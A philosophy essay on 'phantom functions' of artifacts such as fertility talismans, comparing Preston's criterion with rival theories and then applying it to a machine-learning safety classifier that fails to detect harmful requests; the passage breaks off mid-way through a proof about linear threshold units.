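Under Preston's criterion, the proper function of talismans is to promote fertility, because that effect would make sense of how people use them. Some critics think she should have kept the requirement of past success. Others think that without past success the function must come from people's intentions, and that she should admit it.

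### Purposes, standards and copies of prototypes

Holm argues in *The Problem of Phantom Functions* that the criterion cannot ground two defining features of a proper function: the item is there for a purpose, and there is a standard by which to judge it. Holm also argues that the criterion is inconsistent with Preston's own account of how copies of novel prototypes get their functions.

The worry about purpose is easiest to see if we compare talismans with plates. The success of earlier plates helps to explain why there are plates now, but nothing a talisman has ever done explains in the same way why there are talismans. People carve and buy them because they believe talismans promote fertility, and this belief seems to explain the whole practice. We have to mention fertility to explain the practice, but only as part of what people believe. Similarly, we have to mention fairies to explain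 why villagers put out milk for them, though no fairy plays any part in it.

Preston can reply that people also buy plates because of a belief, since they expect plates to hold food. But they expect this because plates do hold food, while the belief in talismans has other sources, such as what grandparents say and the birth of children who would have been born anyway. Whether this difference matters depends on what a purpose is. Holm is right if a thing can have a purpose only through what things like it have done. If it is enough that a whole community makes the thing for some end, talismans have a purpose. This second view is closer to how people ordinarily talk, but it makes the functions of artifacts less like those of hearts, and that likeness was much of the appeal of history-based theories.

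Standards raise a similar difficulty. A corkscrew that can't pull corks falls short of what other corkscrews have done, but no talisman falls short of other talismans in this way, so the standard for talismans has to come from what people expect. Expectations can be very easy to create. Suppose a rumour spreads that plates with a blue rim keep food from spoiling. People buy them to store leftovers, and factories make more. By Preston's criterion, preserving food is now a proper function of blue-rimmed plates, and every one of them fails at it. It is at least as natural to say that the plates are fine and the buyers are misinformed. Preston would presumably accept the result, since she says much the same about vitamin C and colds, but it is strange that a false rumour could give a perfectly good plate a function it fails to perform.

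Preston's 1998 article explains how new artifacts acquire proper functions. A successful new artifact gets reproduced, and in time it has a "history of reproduction contingent upon success" (quoted in Bamford 2021, *Function and forethought in design*). Suppose an inventor builds a prototype of a new kind of can opener. It works, and a factory makes ten thousand copies. On the 1998 account, the copies have the proper function of opening cans from the day they leave the factory, because they exist as a result of the prototype's success at opening cans.

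The 2013 criterion makes this harder to say. It depends on how people have used past items of the type, and so far the only past item is the prototype, which the inventor tried a few times at a workbench, hardly a pattern of use. If we apply the criterion strictly, ten thousand working can openers have no proper function until customers have started using them and the factory has made another batch.

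Preston could reply that such cases are rare. According to Bamford, she counts something with minor changes as a copy and thinks inventors mostly make small changes to existing things. A new can opener would then usually inherit its function from older can openers. Bamford objects that a change can be radical even though it starts from something familiar. Abstract art, for example, was a shock largely because it was still supposed to be art.

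A simpler repair would let an item get its proper function either from past success or from a pattern of use. This gives the expected answers for both the can openers and the talismans. But "proper function" would then cover two different things, and Holm could ask why they deserve the same name.

### Whether intentions do the work

Bamford criticizes the criterion in defense of the traditional view that an artifact's function is its intended use. Lotions for male baldness were once popular, although they did not make hair grow. They also didn't make men taller or slimmer, but nobody would say that doing so was a phantom function of the lotions. In Bamford's view, the difference is that people made, advertised and used the lotions to grow hair. Bamford concludes that Preston's phantom function "needs to be propped up by intentional function".

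Part of this argument does not apply to Preston's criterion. Bamford takes the phantom function to be *failing* to promote hair growth, and points out that a failure can't explain why men bought the lotions. On Preston's criterion, the function is promoting hair growth, and she can distinguish it from making men taller by looking at what the men did. They rubbed the lotion into their scalps, which makes sense as a way to grow hair but not as a way to grow taller.

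Growing hair explains the rubbing only because the men expected hair to grow, but Preston already gives shared expectations this role. She and Bamford therefore agree that phantom functions depend on people with beliefs and aims. They disagree about whether a function comes from a shared practice or from designers' aims.

Preston asked why the designer's purpose should count for more than the user's. Bamford replies that designers have an obligation to serve users' purposes. A *design brief* sets out what an artifact must do and under what conditions, and the designer must satisfy it. The brief can be vague or unwritten. A carver who thinks talismans are nonsense and carves them only for the money presumably still works to an implied brief for something that promotes fertility. Bamford and Preston would then agree about what the carver's talismans are for.

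They have more trouble agreeing about fire escapes. From 1860, New York City required large tenements without a fireproof internal stair to have fireproof outside balconies connected by stairs. Tenants dried washing, stored household goods and slept on them. Many were blocked or so badly built that nobody could have escaped by them. Bamford argues that escape was still their proper function, and that building regulations, rather than actual use, explain why there came to be so many.

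Preston can easily explain why drying washing was not the fire escape's proper function, since no landlord put one up because tenants needed somewhere to hang their sheets. She has more trouble explaining why escape was its proper function. If a pattern of use is what people regularly do with a thing, escaping was a small part of it. She would have to count installing a fire escape and keeping it clear as ways of using it. This is reasonable, and we would need to say the same about spare tyres. But the "use" then consists mostly of preparing for something that may never happen, and it is hard to describe preparation without mentioning someone's intentions. This seems to me a better argument for Bamford's view than the lotions are.

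Koslicki thinks that accounts based on makers' intentions and Preston's account, based on users' practices, both give people too much authority, because makers and users can be a poor guide to what kind of thing they have. Koslicki and Massin propose to classify artifacts by their capacities instead. They argue that faith-based artifacts are counterexamples to the view that something belongs to a kind if its maker intended it to. Someone could accept this claim about kinds and still hold that a talisman is *for* promoting fertility.

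### Whether talismans exist for an effect they do have

Parsons defends Preston's 1998 view, which he calls the evolutionary theory, against her own later objection that phantom functions refute it. One way to defend such a theory is to look for a real effect that has kept the artifact in production. This works well for prisons. Jeremy Bentham imagined the penitentiary as "a mill for grinding rogues honest", and Bamford points out that penitentiaries flourished without making rogues honest. But they did lock people up, which may be enough to explain why governments built more of them.

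The best candidate for a talisman's function is reassurance. This can be its function even if people don't make talismans to reassure anyone, because the evolutionary theory does not require anyone to intend the effect. Artiga accepts unintended functions and suggests that the people who used totem poles probably did not know the poles' real function. The same may be true of people who use talismans. We therefore need to know whether reassurance keeps talismans in production.

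Couples who believe that fertility talismans work would still buy them even if owning one made them no calmer, because they want a child. If they stopped believing, the talisman they own would no longer reassure them, and they would have no reason to buy another. This suggests that the belief explains both the sales and the reassurance. If so, reassurance is a by-product, like the noise of the heart.

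But perhaps couples who feel calmer recommend the carver to their friends, while couples who feel nothing throw the figure away. Reassurance would then add to the demand and have a fair claim to be a function of talismans on the evolutionary theory, even though it depends on a false belief. A sugar pill given to calm a patient works only if the patient takes it for medicine, but calming the patient is still what the pill is for.

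In *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, Juvshik describes someone who builds a chair to calm down after a quarrel. That is the person's reason for making the chair, but calming people is not the chair's function. The carpentry helped, and it would be odd to hand the person the finished chair the next time they were upset. A stress ball, by contrast, has the function of calming people.

A talisman is like the stress ball in that handing it to an anxious believer may well calm them. But if the carver said, "This will make you feel better, but it won't help you to have a child," a believer who accepted this would probably put the talisman down, whereas people readily buy stress balls just to feel better.

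So reassurance may be one of a talisman's functions, depending on what sustains the demand. To rule out promoting fertility as another, we would also have to assume that only real effects can be proper functions, which Preston now denies.

For other phantom functions, it is hard to find any suitable effect. Juvshik recalls Preston's example of the beaked masks that doctors wore against the plague in the seventeenth century, on the mistaken theory that bad air spread the disease. The masks gave no protection, but people went on making them well into the nineteenth century. Perhaps they made doctors feel safe enough to visit the sick. The tapered tails of old racing cars are a harder case, because designers copied them because they believed a false theory of drag, and nobody needed reassurance. A defender of the evolutionary theory could say that the tails had no proper function and that the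 designers were wrong to think they did. This is consistent, but it means giving up the intuition that phantom functions are functions.

### Artiga's Dual-Aspect Theory

Artiga tries to keep that intuition by combining intentions with a history of success. On the Dual-Aspect Theory, doing F is a *paradigm* function of an artifact, meaning a clear and central case, if and only if it meets two conditions:

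1. *Reproduction:* the artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced at least partly because things of that type did F.
2. *Intention:* someone with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for doing F.

An effect that meets only one of these conditions is still a function, though a *marginal* one. An effect that meets neither is not a function. Artiga's examples cover all four combinations:

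| Item and effect | Reproduced because of it? | Intended? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer driving nails | Yes | Yes | Paradigm function |
| Totem pole strengthening a group | Yes | No | Marginal function |
| Amulet protecting against the evil eye | No | Yes | Marginal function |
| Rock blocking the wind | No | No | No function |

The control requirement prevents idle thoughts from creating functions. If someone sitting at home decides that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest, the tower does not acquire a new function. But Artiga understands control very broadly. If I leave some plants in my garden uncut because I know my neighbour is allergic to them, the plants have the function of annoying my neighbour.

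An amulet meets the intention condition because people make and wear it for protection, but it fails the reproduction condition because no amulet has ever protected anyone from the evil eye. Artiga thinks it is right to call the amulet's function marginal, partly because the function explains so little about the object. People can predict hardly anything about how an amulet looks from knowing what it is for, though they can work out a good deal about an umbrella's shape that way.

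This is less convincing for some phantom functions than for others. The nazar is shaped like an eye, presumably because of the belief in the evil eye. Designers gave the racing cars' tails their shape only because they thought it reduced drag. A false belief can shape an artifact as thoroughly as a true one, so a function that is marginal by Artiga's definition can still explain a great deal.

Artiga claims that the theory describes one kind of function rather than two, with clearer and less clear cases. Penguins, for comparison, can't fly but are birds in the same sense as other birds. But penguins share feathers and eggs with other birds, while the amulet's function and the totem pole's function share neither of Artiga's conditions, since one is only intended and the other only explains reproduction. It is hard to see what single property the two functions share, although by Artiga's own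 ranking this would be a minor fault.

Preston argues that intention-based accounts can't explain all phantom functions, because people sometimes keep making a thing out of tradition or respect for authority, without intending to use it for its supposed effect or even believing it could have that effect. Artiga replies that this counts only against theories on which the intention that gives an artifact its function must also explain why people reproduce it. The Dual-Aspect Theory doesn't require this. If a carver makes a figure purely out of habit and a couple buys it to help them conceive, the couple's intention is enough to give it that function, even though it doesn't explain why the carver made it.

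This answers Preston's argument as long as somebody has the intention. But carvers in a village might make the figures because their parents did, and couples might put them by the bed because that is the custom, with nobody thinking about fertility. Artiga would then have to appeal to the intentions of whoever designed the first figures, or deny that the present ones have the function. Preston would face much the same choice, because custom now explains what people do with the figures, and fertility only helps explain how the custom began.

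Preston's criterion separates shared practices from private hopes better than Artiga's theory does. Suppose one man carries a pebble because he thinks it will help him have children. On Artiga's theory, promoting fertility is a marginal function of both the pebble and a talisman. On Preston's criterion, it is a proper function of the talisman but not of the pebble, because nobody reproduces such pebbles. Artiga can reply that the two conditions come in degrees, and that the talisman's function is less marginal because its designers, makers and users all intend the same thing.

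### Whether the belief must be justified

Under the Dual-Aspect Theory, even an unreasonable intention can create a function. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) sets a stricter standard. A person justifiably ascribes a function to an item only if they believe that it has the relevant capacity, believe that the plan for using it works partly because of that capacity, and can justify both beliefs. The plan and the beliefs must also pass between people, typically from designer to user. A justified belief can be false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Houkes and Vermaas as allowing a function to be a "supposed or actual" capacity. Their verdict on a talisman therefore depends on what counts as a justification. Users may rely on what others tell them, but MacIntyre explains that the chain of testimony should ideally lead back to scientific or professional sources. A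 couple might have some justification if they had heard about talismans only from people they had every reason to trust, but not if they knew the medical evidence.

A requirement of this kind rules out absurd claims, such as that a tea bag has the function of taking someone to the moon. Artiga thinks it rules out too much. Oscillococcinum is a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart to one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ parts of water. Artiga argues that when scientists object that nothing so dilute could treat an illness, they assume that the remedy's function is to treat illness and complain that it can't do so. That is a natural way to describe their complaint, but they could also mean only that the remedy doesn't do what its makers say it does.

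Artiga's other example is a phone so badly damaged that its owner no longer expects it to work. The owner will probably still think the phone has a function, although nothing now supports the belief that it can perform that function. Houkes and Vermaas reply that whether it has one depends on whether someone could repair the phone. Artiga objects that a new repair technique could then give a phone its function back without anyone touching it.

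Applied to a fertility talisman that many couples use and that has never helped any of them to conceive, the accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Is promoting fertility its function? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preston's 1998 view | No, though reassurance might be | No talisman has ever promoted fertility, but reassurance may help to keep talismans in production |
| Preston's 2013 criterion | Yes, a proper function | It makes sense of how people use talismans, and this use keeps them in production |
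| Bamford | Yes | It is the effect that people intend talismans to have |
| Artiga | Yes, but a marginal one | People intend it, but no talisman has ever done it |
| Houkes and Vermaas | Only for people who can justify the belief that talismans work | A function can rest on a false belief, but not on an unjustified one |

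## How a phantom function differs from a failed prototype and from a malfunction

Preston's definition of a phantom function covers only types of artifact that people regularly reproduce, such as fertility talismans. It is not enough that a maker meant a thing to do something it could not do, since that is also true of many things that, for Preston, have no function at all. One of Artiga's examples is Ali Razeghi, who claimed in 2013 to have invented a time machine. Newspapers doubted that the machine could work, but they generally accepted that its function was to bring the future to the present. If Razeghi did build a machine and nobody ever copied it, then by Preston's definition it does not have a phantom function, whatever he hoped it would do.

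The looser description has some support from Artiga, who counts a function as a phantom if no item of the kind has ever been able to perform it. A kind can have just one member. This definition fits Artiga's theory, in which an inventor's intention can create a function. Preston needs the narrower definition because she denies that intention is enough to create one.

### Why a failed prototype has no function

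A *novel prototype* is the first item of a new kind, with no ancestors that it was copied from. Koslicki reports that, for Preston, novel prototypes either do a completely new job or do an old job in a completely new way. Many prototypes are not novel in this sense. If a company builds its first toaster with wider slots and it fails to toast, it is a toaster that doesn't work, because it still descends from toasters that toasted bread, despite the small change to its slots.

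Koslicki's failed can opener has no such ancestors and can't open cans, so it can have a function only if the inventor's intention gives it one. Preston argues against this by comparing inventors with people who find new uses for old things:

1. The first cook to press tofu with plates has a new purpose in mind, just as the inventor of the can opener does.
2. The cook's purpose does not give the plates a new proper function. If it did, every passing use would create one.
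3. The two intentions do not differ in any way that would let the inventor's create a proper function when the cook's cannot.
4. The inventor's intention therefore does not give the can opener a proper function.

Preston concludes that we should treat a novel prototype like a new use of an old thing. If the prototype works, it has a system function, and its copies can acquire a proper function later.

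The disputed step concerns the two intentions. The inventor shaped some metal for the purpose, while the cook used the plates as they were. But people who find new uses for things often alter them a little, and Preston points out that much of what we call design consists of new uses for existing things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who brings a shell home from the beach to use as a paperweight, and who might wash or polish it first. It is hard to say at what point this person has made something. A difference of degree could still matter, but it seems a poor basis for giving one item a full proper function and the other none.

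MacIntyre also argues that an inventor's intention can't settle what an invention is for, because then the inventor could never be wrong about it and nobody could overrule the inventor later. People do overrule inventors, as they did when a wallpaper cleaner became the toy Play-Doh. Cleaning wallpaper and play have each kept the putty in production at some time, so each is a candidate for its proper function. The intended function of a failed prototype is not a candidate, because there has been no reproduction for it to explain.

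On its own, the Play-Doh case shows only that an inventor's intention does not permanently settle a thing's function. That intention might still have given the putty its original function. The philosopher Simon Evnine bases the nature of artifacts on their makers' intentions and, as Koslicki explains, holds that people who deliberately put a thing to a new use can become the makers of a new kind of thing. The toy would then be a different kind of artifact from the wallpaper cleaner, and each would have the function its own makers intended. So Preston's case against the failed can opener rests mainly on her comparison with the cook.

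### What it costs to deny the function

Most people would say that a prototype has a function before it works. Artiga imagines Otto Sundback, the inventor of the zipper, with an early version that does not yet hold two edges together. Sundback might well think that its function is to join the edges and that it can't yet. Engineers also seem to talk this way when they test a prototype and find that it doesn't do what it is supposed to do.

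Preston can account for most of this talk with the idea of an intended function. Sundback has an aim, the early zipper does not achieve it, and he can learn from the failure how to build a better one. Engineers can test a device against a written specification without assuming that the specification gives the device a proper function. Testing a piece of driftwood against a specification for oars, for example, would not make rowing its proper function.

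A harder case for Preston is a prototype that works and then breaks. Suppose the new can opener opens cans for a month before its cutting wheel jams. It has lost its system function, and it never had a proper function because it is still the only one of its kind. On her account, it is therefore not malfunctioning, although it clearly seems to be. She could reply that the wheel is malfunctioning, since cutting wheels have a long history. But that reply doesn't cover cases where the new arrangement of parts has failed, rather than a familiar part.

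Koslicki also argues that if the failed can opener has no function, and the inventor's intention does not count, it is unclear what kind of artifact it is, and we have no principled way to say which changes it could survive. She acknowledges that Preston was writing about functions, not kinds. Preston could reply that the device belongs to no functional kind and is a piece of metalwork that its inventor hoped would open cans. That reply is acceptable only if an artifact can exist without belonging to a functional kind.

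### What the maker's intention can do on other accounts

Millikan reaches the opposite verdict, that the failed device is a defective can opener. On her theory, the device has the derived proper function of opening cans because its inventor intended it to open them, just as a chameleon's new colour derives its function from the mechanism that produces it. The skin may turn the wrong colour, or the inventor may misjudge the strength of a spring, but the function stays the same. MacIntyre quotes Preston's description of derived functions as full proper functions, with the same standards as those that come from a history of copying.

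Millikan's theory treats a failed prototype and a talisman alike, because the maker of each meant it to do something it can't do. Preston's theory distinguishes them. In Koslicki's example, someone makes an amulet to keep off evil spirits, other people copy it, and eventually a whole community wears them. Millikan's theory can give the first amulet the same function as the thousandth. For Preston, the thousandth has a phantom function but the first had none when it was new, even if the two are exactly alike and their owners wear them for the same reason.

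Any theory that bases functions on history will sometimes distinguish between things that are exactly alike, though this may seem arbitrary. Preston also avoids an awkward consequence of letting one person's intention suffice to give a thing a function. Evnine imagines an eccentric who shapes a lump of butter and is convinced that it is an airplane. If the maker's intention is enough, the butter is supposed to fly and is a very bad airplane.

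Theories based on intentions do not have to accept this. Amie Thomasson compares the inventor of a new kind of artifact to a parent naming a child. The inventor decides what it takes to belong to the new kind and can't be wrong about that. But the inventor can fail to make a thing of that kind, because Thomasson requires the intention to be largely successful. If opening cans is essential to what the inventor has in mind, a device that can't open any may not be a can opener.

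Evnine allows more failure than this, since a shoe with spikes inside it is still a shoe if it resembles wearable shoes closely enough. The first amulet has no predecessors to resemble, so Evnine requires that the belief that it works be, to some degree, widely shared in the maker's community. This brings Evnine close to Preston, because the maker's intention is no longer enough. But if a whole village believed in the amulet on the day somebody made it, Evnine could count it as an amulet at once, while Preston would not give it the function of protection until people had used and copied amulets.

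### Which requirement Preston gave up

The same disagreement was at the centre of Preston's exchange with Vermaas and Houkes in 2003. MacIntyre lists their four requirements in the order in which they appear in their later book:

1. Artifacts can have both proper functions and accidental ones.
2. The concept of a proper function allows for malfunction.
3. There is some support, such as scientific evidence, for ascribing a function to an artifact, even if the artifact doesn't work.
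4. New artifacts get the functions that they intuitively seem to have.

Theories based on reproduction have trouble with the fourth requirement, and Preston replied that theories based on intentions fail the first. She suggested that the list of requirements may be inconsistent.

A theory that gives a new artifact a proper function straight away must base that function on something already present when the artifact is new, and the obvious candidate is somebody's intention. But the cook who presses tofu with plates has an intention too, so the theory may have to count pressing tofu as a proper function of plates. Requiring a history of reproduction would avoid this, but new artifacts have no such history. The theory therefore needs something that is present at invention but missing from passing uses. Houkes and Vermaas look for it in the plan that a designer passes on to users. However, a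 cook can also pass on a plan, by telling friends how to press tofu.

Preston says in her abstract that she gives up the fourth requirement, which in MacIntyre's list concerns new artifacts. Artiga instead describes her as giving up phantom functions, which are not on that list.

Artiga's description is understandable because Artiga uses the term "phantom function" broadly. It covers a new device that can't do its intended job, and Preston does deny that such a device has that function. But fertility talismans have been around for a long time, so her view of new artifacts doesn't settle what the talismans are for. Preston could therefore later accept phantom functions without changing her mind about prototypes.

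### Why a talisman does not malfunction

A corkscrew that can't pull corks has a proper function and fails to perform it. So does a talisman, but it would be odd to say that the talisman was malfunctioning. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, proposes a definition that explains the difference, which she calls "an initial stab". An event is a malfunction of an artifact if and only if

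1. it is a failure of the artifact to perform its intended function, where performing that function is physically possible, and
2. it happens when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, under the conditions for which its makers designed it.

A malfunction can come from poor materials, such as a key made of soft metal, or from damage or bad design. A car that won't start because it has run out of petrol is not malfunctioning, since nobody designed it to run without petrol. A computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old is not malfunctioning either, because a two-year-old is not a competent operator.

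Baker excludes amulets and perpetual motion machines because their purposes are physically impossible to achieve, but she still thinks they have functions. She defines an amulet as an item intended to protect its user and harm the user's enemies. Its owner may say the right incantation and do everything as planned without harming any enemy. Baker contrasts this with a device that fails to operate as expected, exploding because its designer overlooked the pressure of the gas inside. The amulet "operated" exactly as expected but had no effect.

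Baker writes at the start of her discussion that anything with an intended function is subject to malfunction, which can't be right if amulets have intended functions and never malfunction. Her condition about physical possibility is also too loose. Promoting fertility is physically possible, since some medical treatments do it, so every failure of a fertility talisman might count as a malfunction. Harming one's enemies is also possible, but in the case of the amulet, Baker seems to mean that no incantation could cause the harm. We should therefore ask whether things of that kind could perform the function.

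Baker and Preston disagree about failed prototypes because they start with different kinds of function. Baker judges an artifact by what its maker intended. If a new can opener fails to open a can, Baker's definition seems to make this a malfunction due to bad design, since opening cans is possible and the inventor is presumably competent to operate the device. For Preston, the prototype has no proper function, so it can't malfunction.

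Artiga objects that Baker goes too far in the case of amulets. An amulet is supposed to have a certain effect, so we can judge it by whether it has that effect. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the amulet malfunctions. We can judge an item by what it is for or by what other items of its kind can do, and an amulet falls short only in the first way. Calling a corkscrew faulty suggests that something is wrong with this corkscrew in particular, and that we could repair it or buy a better one. Nobody who wants protection from the evil eye will get it by exchanging one nazar for another. (If the string of a nazar snaps, the string has malfunctioned, because other strings hold.)

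The word "malfunction" therefore seems best kept for cases where a thing fails to do what things of its kind can do. Artiga can accept this and still say that every amulet fails to do what it is for.

### Four questions to ask in order

Preston's definition of phantom functions and her later criterion for proper functions together give us a test. To find out whether a thing has a phantom function of producing some effect, we can ask:

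1. **Have people reproduced things of this kind?** If not, the effect is not a proper function, so it can't be a phantom function. The thing has a system function if it contributes the effect to some larger system, and otherwise the effect is not its function at all.
2. **Does a pattern of use call for the effect?** The effect must help to explain how people use these things, and that use must help to keep them in production. If not, the effect is at most a system function or something that somebody intends.
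3. **Has anything of the kind ever produced the effect?** If so, producing it is an ordinary proper function, and an item too damaged or badly made to produce it is malfunctioning.
4. **Could anything of the kind produce it?** If so, the function is an ordinary one that nothing has yet performed. If not, it is a phantom function.

The last question matters because some things never have occasion to perform their function. Many American families built fallout shelters during the Cold War. None of the shelters ever protected a family from a nuclear war, but a well-built one could have. Protection was therefore an ordinary proper function of these shelters, and a shelter with a cracked roof was defective.

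| Item and effect | Reproduced? | Does use call for it? | Ever produced? | Could any produce it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed new can opener, opening cans | No | – | – | – | No function |
| Plate, pressing tofu | Yes | No | – | – | System function only |
| Bent corkscrew, pulling corks | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Proper function, with a malfunction |
| Fallout shelter, protecting a family in a nuclear war | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Proper function not yet performed |
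| Fertility talisman, promoting fertility | Yes | Yes | No | No | Phantom function |

Perpetual motion machines show why the question about reproduction comes first. Baker groups them with amulets because neither could ever do what its maker intended. But if each inventor tried a new design after seeing the earlier ones fail, the machines would be failed prototypes, and on Preston's account none of them would have even the phantom function of producing perpetual motion. If workshops had instead kept copying one design for customers who wanted to run their mills on it, producing perpetual motion would have been its phantom function.

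## Which item has the function, and what it means that it never could perform it

Suppose developers add an output head to a network to detect harmful requests, and after training it doesn't detect them. To decide whether detecting harm is the head's phantom function, we first have to settle what counts as the head, since developers can throw away a set of weights and keep the architecture, or copy the weights onto thousands of machines. We also have to settle when a head is incapable of detecting harmful requests and not merely bad at it.

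No published work appears to apply Preston's theory or the idea of a phantom function to machine learning, so we have to work out the application from her criteria. Ferrario (2025) comes closest in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which asks when two AI systems count as the same artifact. Ferrario treats a trained model both as an artifact in its own right and as part of the system that uses it. He sorts systems into kinds by their intended function, meaning the technical capability their designers want them to have, such as predicting credit risk. Preston would instead look at what people use and copy.

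### Four things that "the harm detector" can mean

Someone who points to the head in a diagram and calls it the harm detector may mean any of these:

- the *slot*, which is the head's place in the architecture and exists before any training
- one *set of trained weights*, the numbers that a single training run put in the slot
- the *copies* of those weights that other people download and run
- the *product kind*, "safety classifier", which includes classifiers from many developers.

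Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), quotes the researcher Chris Olah, who likens a network's weights to a computer program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. This comparison helps to separate the slot from the weights. A slot can detect harm only when it holds suitable weights, just as a games console can play chess only when someone loads a chess program.

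The slot has its own history. Developers keep putting heads of the same design on their networks because these heads turn a long list of numbers into a usable score. On Preston's account, this makes producing a score a proper function of the slot, and even an untrained head performs it. Detecting harm isn't part of that history, since developers use the same design to sort photographs of cats. Naming the slot "harm detector" gives it only an intended function.

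A single set of weights is often a prototype. Suppose a student trains one head by a new method, finds that it flags requests at random, and deletes it. Nobody has copied the head, so for Preston it has no proper function, like the failed can opener. But if the student followed a method that had worked for other people, the head is more like a loaf that didn't rise, which has a proper function but fails to perform it.

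The comparison with bread raises a difficulty, because nobody copied the weights of the earlier heads. Each training run usually starts from different random numbers and ends with different weights. Developers copy the recipe, which consists of the architecture, the data, the loss and the training procedure. This seems enough for reproduction in Preston's sense, since bakers don't model each loaf on a particular earlier loaf, but keep using a recipe because people liked the bread it made. Crawford Elder's notion of a *copied kind*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, suggests a stricter view. Members of a copied kind share a distinctive make-up that people or nature copy because things with that make-up performed well. Heads from two training runs share an architecture but perhaps not a single weight, and most of what distinguishes a good head from a bad one is in the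 weights.

Copies of one set of weights are identical, so they meet even Elder's demand for a shared make-up. Suppose a company publishes its head, and hundreds of other companies install it to block harmful requests and recommend it to one another, although it never learned to detect harm. Detecting harm makes sense of how they use the head, and their use leads to more copies. This meets both conditions of Preston's criterion, so detecting harm is a proper function of the copies. If the copies could never detect harm, this is a phantom function.

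A large number of copies is not enough. If a company puts new weights on a thousand servers before anyone has used them, the thousand copies have no pattern of use, like the ten thousand can openers that have just left the factory.

A part of a network can also spread without anyone using it. Suppose the head comes with a popular language model, which people download to help them write, and nobody ever switches the head on. A million copies of the head may exist, but nobody's use of it helped produce any of them. The head is then a by-product, like the noise of the heart. To show that a component has a phantom function, we therefore need evidence that people rely on the component itself, not only on the network around it.

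Identical copies can also belong to different practices. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) describes a view on which artifacts with the same technical function can differ in identity if they operate in social settings with different norms and expectations. Preston could say something similar about functions. If one group of companies installs the head to detect harm and another installs the same file to detect spam, each practice could give its copies a different proper function.

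A network can be divided into parts other than its named slots. Rabiza mentions a group of units that detects curves in an image network. The group formed during training and was never a module of the architecture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that neurons and other obvious parts often don't match up with jobs, and they doubt that a network has one correct division. This matters most for system functions, where we can choose whichever division explains best. A phantom function requires an item that people use for a job, usually a named slot's weights or a whole classifier.

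### When a failure belongs to a wider kind

A safety classifier that doesn't detect harm well enough looks defective if other safety classifiers do. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) say that an item "dysfunctions" when it performs its function less reliably or effectively than we can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun needs to be only as accurate as other guns of the same type. But an item belongs to several types. If every Olympus Infinity Twin camera failed to take pictures, none would be worse than the others, and the fault would lie in the design. But the whole model would be dysfunctional compared with cameras in general.

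The copies of a failed head are like these cameras. They all perform equally well, so none is faulty compared with the others, but all are faulty compared with safety classifiers in general.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that software can't dysfunction, because if a program doesn't do its job, the mistake is in the design. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this assumes engineers have complete control over what a machine does, which they don't, partly because software is now too complex for any technique to find every fault. The reply seems even stronger for trained weights, which nobody writes. If one training run fails and another with the same architecture, data and loss succeeds, it is hard to blame the failure on the design.

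We still need to know how wide a kind to use. Ferrario notes that each detail we add to the description of a system's job picks out a narrower kind. "Predictor" is too wide to be much use, since it covers both medical risk scores and military targeting software. But a description could also be so detailed that only one set of weights fits it.

The choice of kind can turn a malfunction into a phantom function. Suppose a factory makes ten thousand corkscrews from a faulty mould, and none of them can pull a cork. If their kind is "corkscrews from this mould", no member of the kind could ever do its job. Widening the kind has the opposite effect. If we class fertility talismans as fertility treatments, some members of the kind do work, and a talisman is a very bad treatment.

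Preston's emphasis on copying suggests a way to choose. The factory modelled its corkscrews on corkscrews that worked, so we should judge them as corkscrews, whereas nobody modelled talismans on medical treatments that worked. For a safety classifier, we should ask what its developers copied. If they used a recipe that had already produced working harm detectors, their failed classifier is a dud. If people keep reusing a recipe that has never worked, a phantom function is a serious possibility. The answer won't always be clear, because developers may take the architecture from one project and the data from another.

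### Four grounds for saying that it never could

A network may be unable to detect a property for any of the following reasons, in order from the most thorough incapacity to the least:

1. The property does not exist.
2. The property exists, but the input carries no information about it.
3. The input carries the information, but no setting of the weights could use it to do the job.
4. Some setting could do the job, but these weights did not learn it.

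The order matters because each incapacity entails the less thorough ones below it. If a property doesn't exist, no input can carry information about it. If the input carries no information about the property, no setting of the weights will let the component perform the function, including the present one.

**The property does not exist.** Suppose a company trains a network on photographs of front doors that a feng shui consultant has labelled as having good or bad qi. The network might learn to predict the labels very well, with low loss, but it couldn't detect bad qi because qi doesn't exist. It would work for people who want to know what the consultant would say, but would be no more use than a mirror above the door to people who want to find bad qi.

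**The input carries no information.** Let *y* be 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *x* be the input. The input carries no information about the property if P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*y* = 1) for every *x*, so seeing the input never changes the probability. The chance that the network's answer is right is then the overall frequency of that answer, so the network can't do better than always giving the more common one. For example, a network that predicts the next toss of a fair coin from a photograph of the coin will be right half the time in the long run, whatever its weights.

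More often the input carries some information but not enough. Suppose a school wants a network to detect from an essay whether the student who submitted it wrote it. If one student copies another's essay word for word and both hand it in, the network receives the same input twice and gives the same output twice, so it must be wrong about one of them. A network that also received the students' earlier drafts might classify both correctly. So whether "essay checkers" could do the job depends on whether that kind includes networks with this extra input.

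**No setting of the weights could do the job.** We can prove this for a very simple network. A *linear threshold unit* computes the same kind of weighted sum as the output head, but simply outputs 1 if the sum is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a warehouse wants such a unit to flag parcels that contain exactly one glove of a pair. Let x₁ be 1 if the left glove is in the parcel, and let x₂ be 1 if the right glove is. The unit flags the parcel when

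w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

Logicians call this job *exclusive-or*: the answer should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. There are four possible parcels, and each puts a requirement on the weights:

| Parcel | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No gloves | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| Left glove only | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| Right glove only | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| Both gloves | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

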